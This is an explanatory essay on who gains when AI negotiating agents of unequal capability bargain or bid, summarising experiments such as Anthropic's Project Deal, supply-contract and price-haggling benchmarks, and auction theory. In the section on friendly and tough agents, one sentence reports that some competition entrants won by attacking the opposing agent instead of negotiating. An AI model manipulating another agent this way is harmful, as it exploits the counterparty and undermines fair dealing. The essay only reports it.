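An uneven split doesn't prove that one side had the better negotiator. In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. If the values Nash gives for each item to each of them were in dollars, Bill would gain $12 and Jack $5, even though Nash assumed they were equally skilled. With money, Bill could have kept the ball, which he values more than Jack does, and paid Jack enough for each to gain $9.

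If Hannah's stronger agent gets 65% of the larger surplus, the seller gains $875. That is more than the $700 he would gain against the same agent without the Friday collection, but less than the $1,000 he would gain against the standard agent without it. For his 35% share to be worth $1,000, the surplus would have to grow to about $2,857.

The two sides can find the trade only if someone mentions the move. If the seller mentions it, he also reveals that he can't wait, which weakens his position in Rubinstein's model. If Hannah's agent uses this to push her share from 65% to 75%, the seller gets $625 instead of the $700 he would have gotten by keeping quiet.

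A negotiator who is open about their needs helps create value, but the other side may then claim it. Hiding or exaggerating those needs protects the negotiator's share, but it can prevent both sides from finding a better deal. Lax and Sebenius call this tension the "Negotiator's Dilemma" in *Manager as Negotiator*.

Revealing a deadline can sometimes help a seller. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes Jane, who is selling her car because she is moving overseas. Buyers who know about her deadline might wait for a last-minute bargain. But knowing why she is in a hurry could also reassure buyers who suspect something is wrong with the car, and she might get a higher price.

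The risk a stronger agent poses to the seller depends on what the agent is better at. A model in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* predicts that experienced negotiators will beat naive ones at competitive tasks, especially when they know the other side's preferences and the incentives are high. If the same is true of capable agents, the seller has the most to lose when he shares information with the agent best able to use it.

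Attempts to claim value can also delay agreement. Bac (2001), in *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations*, modeled negotiators who can make misleading offers and found that the early rounds may end in impasse. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, adds that both power differences and pressure from the people a negotiator represents often make it harder to create value. Both problems could arise when a strong agent with a demanding principal faces a weak agent.

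This gives Hannah a reason to want her agent to take less than it could. If the seller is too wary to mention his move, she gets 65% of the original surplus, or $1,300. If he mentions it and her agent takes only 55% of the larger surplus, she gets $1,375 and he gets $1,125. Both do better than if he had stayed silent, but he has to believe in advance that her agent will hold back.

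## What happens when strong and weak AI agents bargain with each other?

If Hannah uses a stronger agent, the seller of her car might lose part of his share, or the agent might save a sale that would have failed. Several research teams have let AI agents bargain with each other to see which happens. Some experiments put a strong model against a weak one. Others give both sides the same model and vary something else, such as the instructions, which helps show where a strong model's advantage comes from.

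### Haggling over a price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, and it made the first offer. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, with five budgets for each product and at most 30 rounds of talks.

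Zhu and colleagues treated the game as zero-sum because the agents negotiated only over price. This holds for completed sales, but a failed sale can leave both sides worse off, and the models differed in how many sales they closed. OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller. As a seller, it also closed fewer sales than average, so its tough bargaining probably prevented some sales that would have benefited both sides.

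The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. When the seller used GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator in the test, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When the buyer used GPT-3.5, changing the seller's model shifted the discount by up to 14.9 points.

One likely reason is that both agents start from the retail price, so they negotiate how far the seller will lower it. A seller's agent that concedes easily does so even to a weak buyer's agent, and even a strong buyer's agent can gain little from a firm one. The seller's agent also knows the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent has to guess how low the seller can go.

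To find out what a mismatch costs, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared seven pairings on the 39 negotiations that all seven completed.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Average payment | Change in payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $1,423,090 | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $1,452,699 | +2.1% |
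| Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | $1,454,633 | +2.2% |
| Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | $1,438,834 | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $1,221,980 | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-7B | 13.1% | $1,314,796 | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-14B | 11.3% | $1,325,570 | −6.9% |

The average payment is high because the products include real estate. The last column is calculated from the payments. For the Qwen-7B buyer, Zhu and colleagues give 2.09%, which doesn't quite match their own figures. Sellers lose a larger share of their profit than the table shows, because it lists what they received before costs. For example, if a dealer pays $8,000 for a car and sells it for $10,000, a 10% price cut halves his profit.

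The table includes only sales that every pairing completed, so it measures transfers but not whether DeepSeek-R1 saved or lost sales.

The experiment also shows a benefit of stronger models that isn't a transfer from the other side. Some budgets were a fifth below the wholesale cost, so no price could suit both sides and the agents should have walked away. Across all budgets, Qwen-7B went over budget as a buyer in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. When the product costs more than the buyer can pay, a better agent prevents a sale that would lower the two sides' combined value.

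Average discounts differed by nearly nine points between the budget levels, partly because agents with plenty to spend often accepted the first price they could afford. Weaker agents sometimes revealed their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price. Part of the gap is automatic, since an agent with a small budget can buy only at a large discount. Still, Hannah might save more by giving her agent a lower limit than by paying for a better model.

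### Project Deal

Unlike those simulated sales, Anthropic's Project Deal involved real goods. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could step in.

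Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to swap the goods.

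Because the models were assigned at random, Anthropic could compare how the same person's belongings sold with each. It estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows how such a gap can arise. Opus asked for $60 and let several interested agents bid it up to $65, while in another run Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. In a second case, the same person bought a broken folding bike both times, paying $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, so the seller's extra $27 came entirely from that buyer.

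Agents weren't randomly paired, though. An Opus agent might get more for a ruby by finding a buyer who wants it more, and Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may be too high for this reason. Unlike getting a higher price from the same buyer, this can raise the total value of the trade, because the ruby goes to someone who values it more. The raw averages are even harder to interpret because the deals being compared may have involved different items. Items sold for an average of $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus.

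Opus users also completed 2.07 more deals each than Haiku users. Both sides normally gain from a voluntary trade, but these extra deals may not all be added value, because a snowboard can be sold only once and each buyer had a limited budget. If an Opus agent buys the snowboard first, a Haiku user may miss it, like the stranger who lost the last restaurant table to Hannah.

The number of deals provides little evidence that Opus enlarged the market. The agents completed 782 transactions across the four runs, with 186 in the real market and an average of about 199 in the other three, two of which included Haiku agents. If Opus agents' extra deals had mostly been new ones, the real market should have had more deals than the mixed ones. A single run may be low by chance, and no run used only Haiku, so it remains unclear how many deals there would have been if nobody had the stronger model. But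 at least some of the extra deals would probably otherwise have gone to other users.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

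The participants answered after seeing the results of all four markets, so they could have compared prices. But they were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and someone who got a snowboard they wanted may not mind paying a few dollars more. With so few people, the survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus. In an ordinary market, the seller of the bike would never find out that another agent could have got $65.

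The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues and spending money their employer had given them. One asked his agent to be "nice and not a haggler". Strangers with more at stake might push harder, so the price gap could be larger in other markets, or smaller where buyers can easily look up what an item is worth. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if people think the more expensive one is worth paying for, although the finding also draws attention to a problem with its product.

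### When the agents can enlarge the total

In Liang and Xu's experiment, AI agents acting for a manufacturer and a retailer negotiate how many units the retailer will buy and the total payment. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60, and only the retailer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, because too small an order misses sales and too large an order leaves unsold stock. The payment then divides that surplus between the two sides.

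Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, both sides used the same model.

| Tier | Share of the possible surplus realised | Contracts that lost money for one side | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |
| Middle | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |

So capability did add value here. Poor contract terms accounted for almost two thirds of the surplus that agents failed to realise, and failed deals for about a quarter. Loss-making contracts accounted for only an eighth, presumably because one side's loss is largely the other's gain. If a retailer's agent overpays by $200, the manufacturer gains $200. An agent that refuses such contracts therefore mainly protects its own principal.

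Two models produced nearly all the loss-making contracts. Of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, 36.2% ended in such a contract, as did 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. Neither model reasons before it answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third baseline model, does, and its rate was 2.9%. The improvement from 19.2% to zero is therefore better evidence of the effect of replacing old models than of the effect of choosing between two recent ones.

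The flagships' advantage also depends on deals losing little value when they are delayed. Liang and Xu told the agents that a deal loses 10% to 60% of its value with every round, depending on the condition and the side. Once they counted that loss, the flagships realised 65.3% of the possible surplus and the baseline models 65.4%. Software can exchange offers in seconds, so the figures in the table are probably more realistic for most uses. But a firm whose manager has to approve every offer could lose much of the benefit.

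To see who gains from a better negotiator, Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 bargain against the weaker GPT-5-mini. The next table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and only the buyer upgrades, 10.4% of the surplus moves from the seller to the buyer. If only the seller upgrades, 6.7% moves from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer then upgrades too, the buyer recovers only 2.7 points and is worse off than before either side paid for a better model.

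Every mixed pair reached agreement. Mixed pairs realised 96.8% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.1% for matched pairs, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Within this model family, then, the better model's gain came almost entirely from the other side's share. GPT-5.2 gained partly by holding out longer when it was selling. Liang and Xu found that giving it more reasoning effort shortened the talks without changing the split, which suggests that its advantage came from the model itself rather than from extra computation.

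A model's tier poorly predicted how well it bargained against models from other vendors. When Liang and Xu had the three flagships bargain with each other, Google's Gemini-3-Pro did best, with 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. Yet when two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained with each other, they realised 98.7% of the possible surplus, about as much as the other flagships did. A model that is good at finding the contract that is best for both sides can still be bad at defending its principal's share.

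Liang and Xu used only flagships in these matches. If one vendor's cheap model faced another vendor's flagship, the gap in capability might be large enough to outweigh the differences between vendors.

The patience written into the instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the four factors in the analysis could explain, and the model's tier for 8%. But those factors explained only about 15% of all the variation. The rest includes chance and differences between vendors. Both sides used the same model in these negotiations, so capability had little opportunity to affect the split. In the pairs that mixed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, patience was still the stronger influence, but by a much smaller margin: it moved the buyer's share by about 40 points, and the choice of model moved it by about 17.

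### Thirteen models against the same opponent

When two language models bargain, it is hard to tell whether one did well or the other did badly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 13 models against the same opponent, a program with a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and an attitude. The program made the opponent's decisions, and a language model only put them into words. Each tested model went through the same 1,800 price negotiations, half as the buyer and half as the seller, using its highest reasoning effort setting if it had one.

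In two thirds of the negotiations, a deal could benefit both sides. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each model closed these deals and the average share of the surplus it won, counting a failed deal as zero. Subtracting a model's average share from its rate of closed deals gives its opponents' average share, which the table shows for five of the models.

| Agent | Deals closed | Agent's average share | Opponent's average share |
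|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 33.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 29.9% |

Suppose a buyer replaces GPT-4o-mini with Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The buyer's share rises by 33 points and the seller's by 14, because many more deals go through. Almost no deals fail with Doubao, so a further upgrade to Claude Opus 4.6 can't add many more. With that upgrade, the buyer gains another 17 points and the seller loses 18.

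A buyer who switches directly from GPT-4o-mini to Opus nearly doubles the total but leaves the seller slightly worse off than before. As in the car example, the seller gains only if the chance of a deal rises enough to make up for his smaller share.

These averages weight every negotiation equally, whatever its surplus. The program also makes toughness unusually safe because it never walks away from an offer within its limit. A person selling a car might refuse a low but acceptable offer out of annoyance, and then the toughest agent would lose some deals.

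Newer or larger models don't always bargain better. Claude Opus 4.7 won 66.0%, less than Opus 4.6. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model from Google, won 64.0%, more than GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 11 of the models using price data for real products on Amazon, and the ranking stayed much the same, though the stronger models tended to do better than before and the weaker ones worse.

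### Why knowing the other side doesn't help much

More capable models seem likely to be better at working out what a stranger wants. Current models are fairly good at this, but they often fail to benefit from what they learn.

Zhang and colleagues had 13 models negotiate with opponents whose wording either revealed their attitude or revealed little about it. All 13 won less when the wording revealed the attitude, by 0.9 to 6.3 points of the surplus. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much, and pressure also made them bargain badly.

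Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude at each round. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best strategy they could calculate, and it made GPT-4o-mini do worse. When they revealed the opponent's actual characteristics, Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap, while GPT-4o-mini still gained very little. A seller may therefore lose less to a strong agent by dropping hints than by telling it his minimum price.

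Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied preferences instead of price limits in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty. Both sides used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In some trials, an agent got a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. Scores run from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for the agent's ideal contract.

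| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The agents' written reasoning showed that they usually identified the other side's priorities early and correctly. The seller's agent then used this information to give the buyer what it wanted, without getting much in return. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those that didn't.

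Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making each agent state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. Individual offers became more orderly, but the contracts were no more efficient. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much each side cared about price. That fits what happened with the ruby in Project Deal, where Opus started $20 higher and finished $30 higher. Part of a strong model's advantage may simply be a bolder opening offer, which Hannah could ask a cheap agent to make.

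Cosentino and colleagues tested only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 and didn't pair a strong model with a weak one, so their results don't show that capability is useless in negotiation. The results suggest that much of the danger to counterparties who reveal their needs is still to come. Models that learn to trade concessions properly could find more deals that suit both sides, but they could also take more from people who are open with them.

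### Friendly and tough agents

If good instructions can partly make up for a weaker model, a cheap agent might also bargain well. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) tested this in a competition where every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and only the participants' instructions differed. Their first version covers about 120,000 negotiations between agents from 253 participants. According to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the later journal version covers more than 180,000.

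The agents negotiated a chair's price, a rental contract and a job offer. The contract and the job offer involved several issues, so the two sides could increase their combined gain by trading concessions. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score the agents' instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. An agent could be both warm and dominant by being friendly while still insisting on its own interests.

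Warm agents reached agreement more often. When there were several issues, they also created more value and earned more for themselves on average. This advantage came from reaching more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones and did not create significantly more value. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made, but those deals created less value in total.

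The best all-round agent had instructions to think through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. The agents it dealt with also rated it highly. Some other participants did well by attacking the other side's agent instead of bargaining with it, which is more a matter of security than of negotiating skill.

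These are correlations, and the warm instructions may have been better in other ways too. The choice of model also limits how far the result applies. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini closed barely half of the deals that could have benefited both sides, so it had much to gain from keeping the other side talking. Friendliness may make much less difference for models that already close 99% of such deals.

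Project Deal's results seem to contradict the finding about dominance. Some employees asked their agents to negotiate hard, and Anthropic found that this had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the instructions' effect on sale prices was no longer significant.

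Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its experiment was somewhat better suited to detecting the effect of the model. Opus and Haiku could each try to sell the same person's belongings, while the effect of aggressive instructions had to be estimated by comparing different people who owned different things. With only 69 participants, a modest effect would be easy to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues had more than 100,000 negotiations on a single model, and their participants had practised writing instructions.

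### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Liang and Xu conclude that more capable models create more value, but that their advantage in dividing it doesn't carry over from one vendor's models to another's. Project Deal and the tournament by Zhu and colleagues suggest that a better agent takes value from the other side. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which side had the stronger model. Liang and Xu measured added value in negotiations where both sides used the same model. When they gave only one side a better model from the same family, that side took a larger share, as in Project Deal.

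Whether a better agent helps the other side also depends on how well the old one performed. GPT-4o-mini and similar models agree to bad contracts or lose mutually beneficial deals, so replacing them can benefit both sides. Once an agent closes nearly every worthwhile deal, a better one can help the other side only by finding terms that increase the total surplus, which is impossible when they negotiate only over price. In the supply contracts, agents could increase the surplus by choosing a better quantity, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini already realised almost all the possible surplus when they dealt with each other.

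In the Project Deal market, someone's stronger agent could also make other users miss out on an item, even if they never negotiated with it. Two-sided tests leave out this kind of loss, and looking only at the prices of completed deals would overlook it too.

None of these experiments includes the models on sale in late November 2026. If today's cheap models already close nearly every worthwhile deal, paying for a better one will have much the same effect as upgrading from Doubao to Opus 4.6, where almost all of the buyer's gain came from the seller. An upgrade could benefit both sides more if cheap models still often fail to close such deals.

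## Who pays when one bidder has a better agent?

When two sides haggle over a price, whatever one side gains by using a better agent comes from the other. In an auction, the seller may lose, rival bidders may lose instead, or nobody may lose. Which of these happens depends on the auction's rules and on whether the item is worth the same to everyone.

### When predicting a rival is useless

Suppose A and B want the same painting. It is worth $60 to A and $80 to B, and neither knows the other's figure. In a second-price auction, both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. If both bid what the painting is worth to them, B wins, pays $60 and gains $20.

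Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, explained why neither bidder can do better than bidding their own value. A bidder's own bid decides only whether they win, because the other bid sets the price. If B bid $70, she would still pay $60, and if she bid $55, she would lose the painting. To win, A would have to bid more than $80, and he would then pay $80 for something worth $60 to him. So an agent that can predict the other bid has no advantage over one that bids its principal's value. Vickrey counted this among the method's main benefits, since bidders save the effort of guessing what others will do. His argument assumes that the bidders don't collude.

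A better agent can still correct mistakes. Suppose B's cheap agent bids only $55 by mistake, so A wins at that price and gains $5. If B upgrades to an agent that bids $80, she wins at $60 and gains $20. The seller gets $5 more, A loses his $5, and the total rises by $20. A had gained that $5 only because B's old agent bid too low.

Small changes to the rules can make strategy matter again. On eBay, bidders tell the site their maximum and it bids only as much as they need to stay ahead, which is close to a second-price auction. But they can raise their maximum until the auction closes, so waiting until the last moment leaves rivals no time to respond. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated such auctions with GPT-4o as the bidders. With a fixed closing time, the winner made the decisive bid in the last period in 19 of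 30 auctions. When the rules extended the auction after a late bid, this happened in 2 of 30.

### When the winner pays their own bid

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A bidder who bids the full amount the item is worth to them gains nothing, so bidders have to bid less to gain anything. How much less depends on what they expect the others to bid.

Say A and B each know only that the other's value could be anything from $0 to $100, with every figure equally likely. If B always bids half her value, her bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $50, and a bid of b beats it with probability b/50. A's expected gain is

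(60 − b) × b / 50

This is highest when b is 30, which is half of A's value. The same reasoning applies to B, so both bid half their value. A bids $30, and B wins with a bid of $40 and gains $40. Vickrey showed that with N bidders, each should bid (N − 1)/N of their value.

Now suppose A's stronger agent predicts B's bid and offers $41. A wins and gains $19, the seller gets an extra dollar, and B loses her $40 gain. Of that $40, $20 goes to A and the seller, and the other $20 is wasted because the painting goes to the person who values it less.

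If the painting is worth $100 to A, he would have won anyway with a bid of $50. The prediction lets him win with $41 instead, and only the seller loses. The last row of the table averages over all the values A and B might have.

| Effect of predicting B's bid | A | B | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A values the painting at $60 | +$19 | −$40 | +$1 | −$20 |
| A values the painting at $100 | +$9 | $0 | −$9 | $0 |
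| Average over all values | +$12.50 | −$8.33 | −$8.33 | −$4.17 |

On average, the rival and the seller lose equally. B can't protect herself by bidding differently, even if she knows what A's agent can do. She now wins only when her bid is higher than A's value, and bidding half her value is still her best response. These figures are an upper limit, since no agent predicts every bid perfectly.

The waste comes from differences between the bidders. If everyone holds back the same fraction of their value, the person who wants the item most still makes the highest bid. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), which simulates auctions where AI models compete to answer users' questions, explains that low bids alone don't reduce total value, and that the wrong bidder wins only when bidders hold back by different amounts. Vickrey also expected first-price auctions to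 allocate items badly when bidders differ a lot in information or sophistication, which could easily be true of strong and weak agents.

### When the item is worth the same to everyone

Oil rights are different, because a field contains the same amount of oil whoever wins it. Bidders disagree about its value only because they have different information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) says this "common-values" model fits mineral rights and financial assets well, but notes that most real auctions combine common and private values.

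Suppose a field is worth $60 million, and three firms estimate it at $50 million, $60 million and $70 million. The estimates are right on average. If each firm bids $5 million below its estimate, the most optimistic one wins at $65 million and loses $5 million. This is called the winner's curse. The highest estimate is usually too high, so winning suggests that a firm overestimated.

A stronger agent would allow for this. If the most optimistic firm's agent bids $57 million instead, it still beats the next bid of $55 million, and the firm gains $3 million. The upgrade is worth $8 million to the firm, and all of that comes from the seller, because the field is worth $60 million no matter who wins.

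An agent might also learn more about the field than its rivals. *Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) analysed a first-price auction with one better-informed bidder. Suppose everyone knows that a field is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 million. If nobody knows more than that, competition pushes the price up to the average value of $50 million.

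Now one firm learns the field's exact value. A rival that keeps bidding $50 million will win mainly when the field is worth less than that. It does best by varying its bid unpredictably between $0 and $50 million, while the informed firm bids half the true value. The informed firm then gains $16.7 million on average, and the less informed bidders earn zero, a result that also appears in an earlier working paper by Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Webber. They would have earned zero without the informed firm too, so the seller bears the entire loss.

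But the rivals may not realise that someone knows more. If they keep bidding $50 million, the informed firm slightly outbids them when the field is worth more than that and lets them win it when it is worth less.

| Average gain, in millions | Informed firm | Other bidders | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the value | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| One firm knows, and the others allow for it | $16.7 | $0 | $33.3 |
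| One firm knows, and the others don't realise | $12.5 | −$12.5 | $50 |

Who bears the loss when one firm has a better agent depends on how good its rivals' agents are. Sophisticated agents bid cautiously, which shifts the loss to the seller, while rivals with naive agents bear it themselves.

One possible defence for the seller is to provide expert appraisals. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) found that a policy of doing so can raise the expected price. In the example, publishing the field's true value would remove the informed firm's advantage and bring the average price back to $50 million.

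### Paying to know first

The informed firm in the example would pay up to $16.7 million for a survey, even if the survey only moved money from the seller to the firm. If the survey cost $10 million, the firm would have a net gain of $6.7 million, the seller would lose $16.7 million, and the survey would produce nothing of value to anyone else.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, Hirshleifer (1971) distinguished foreknowledge, which is early access to facts that everyone will eventually learn, from discovery, which uncovers something that would otherwise stay hidden. Foreknowledge can be very profitable to a trader, but it benefits society only if it arrives in time to improve what people do. For example, a survey showing that a field is dry is useful if it saves someone the cost of drilling.

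The same distinction applies to agents. An agent that reads a company's results a second before other traders do helps its principal at their expense. An agent that spots a fault in the company's product may also help the company's customers, if someone acts on what it finds.

The best measurements of what people will spend to know something before others do come from stock trading. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news moves a price, some traders rush to cancel their outdated offers while others rush to accept them. The trader whose message arrives first wins, even if it is only a few millionths of a second ahead.

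Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that track the same American share index. When one price moves, the other follows almost immediately, and a trader who acts in between makes a nearly riskless profit. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Competition made traders faster but did not eliminate these profits, which Budish and colleagues estimated at about $75 million a year for this pair alone. One company spent around $300 million on a new cable to cut about three milliseconds from the round trip between the two cities.

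Ordinary trade records show only who won each race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. It found about one race a minute in the average large company's shares, and races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

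The direct losers are traders whose out-of-date offers are accepted by faster firms. They protect themselves by leaving a wider gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, which makes trading more expensive for other investors. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost about half a basis point, or $5 on every $100,000 traded, and that getting rid of them would cut this part of the cost of trading by 17%. They put the amount at stake in share trading worldwide at around $5 billion a year, an estimate that relies on extending results from one exchange to many others. The waste is whatever part of that amount firms spend trying to be faster than each other.

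Language models are far too slow for these races, but agents could still race each other wherever a bargain goes to whoever replies first.

### Do stronger models win more or pay less?

The experiments with language models mostly confirm that the rules matter. Shah and colleagues tested five models in auctions with three bidders and told each bidder to make as much profit as possible. They measured how far bids were from the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The table compares GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers.

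| Average error | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 27.6% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, private values | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| First-price, common value | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 40.6% | 14.8% |

The common-value rows use a different yardstick, so they are comparable only with each other.

With private values, GPT-4o's wrong bids were mostly too high in first-price auctions and mostly too low in second-price ones. Replacing it with GPT-5-mini would therefore probably lower the seller's revenue in a first-price auction and raise it in a second-price auction. Shah and colleagues never mixed models in the same auction, so they didn't measure how much a GPT-4o bidder loses to a better rival. Even GPT-5-mini made large errors when the item had the same value for every bidder. If a better-informed agent entered such an auction, the other bidders might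 well bid naively and lose money.

More effort can also correct overbidding. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small reasoning models a menu of possible bids, with the estimated chance that each would win, and asked them to pick the bid with the highest expected profit. A calculator can do this exactly. In the version based on eBay prices, when the researchers cut the reasoning off at 768 tokens, the models' wrong choices lost them 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids earned. The mistakes tended towards the highest bid on the menu, which wins more often but leaves less profit.

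When five of the models were also allowed to reason for up to 4,096 tokens, each closed 91% to 100% of the gap between its performance without reasoning and its performance with the calculator. The extra computing cost at most about a cent per decision, while even the least valuable auction offered an expected profit of $1.75. For a task this simple, the bidder needs a little more reasoning or a calculator, rather than a more capable model. Sellers would lose the excess that winning bidders had been paying.

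Differences between the models are clearer in harder auctions. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 11 models acted as sellers bidding for customers. In each round, the model and three rule-based rivals each offered 24 simulated customers a product at a price, and each customer took the offer that suited them best. The model had to infer what customers wanted from the winning offers and who made them.

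Winning more often didn't always mean earning more. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of the time and made $2,614, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 67.8% and made $2,769 because it earned more on each sale. Opus cost $890 per game to run, compared with $186 for Gemini, so if the simulated profits had been real money, Gemini's owner would have had more left after running costs. A simple learning program made $1,426, which was more than six of the 11 models made at their usual settings.

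The amount of reasoning made a large difference here too. GPT-5.4 won 36% of the time and made $0.40 per sale with no reasoning, compared with 76% and $1.38 at a high setting. Its rivals therefore lost business. Customers may have gained or lost, because the agent charged a higher margin but may also have offered products that suited them better.

Ahmed and colleagues also calculated how much more GPT-5.4 could have earned at the high setting with complete information. It missed $1,570 by losing customers it could profitably have won, and $5,058 by earning less than it could have from customers it did win. Much of that second amount could come from raising prices. As these agents improve, the cost may therefore shift from rival sellers to the agent's own customers.

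*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) mixes different models in the same game. Four players bid for cards, bluff and bargain over 50 to 60 turns, and the winner of an auction normally pays their own bid. Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9% of its games, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. Weaker models overpaid and sometimes bid against themselves.

But a simple program called TrackerAgent outranked six of the seven language models. It tracks the cards and money everyone has shown, then bids just above its estimate of what a rival can afford. A's $41 bid used much the same trick, which doesn't require a language model. All seven models were cheap and run at low effort, so stronger models might beat the program easily.

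### When bidders stop competing

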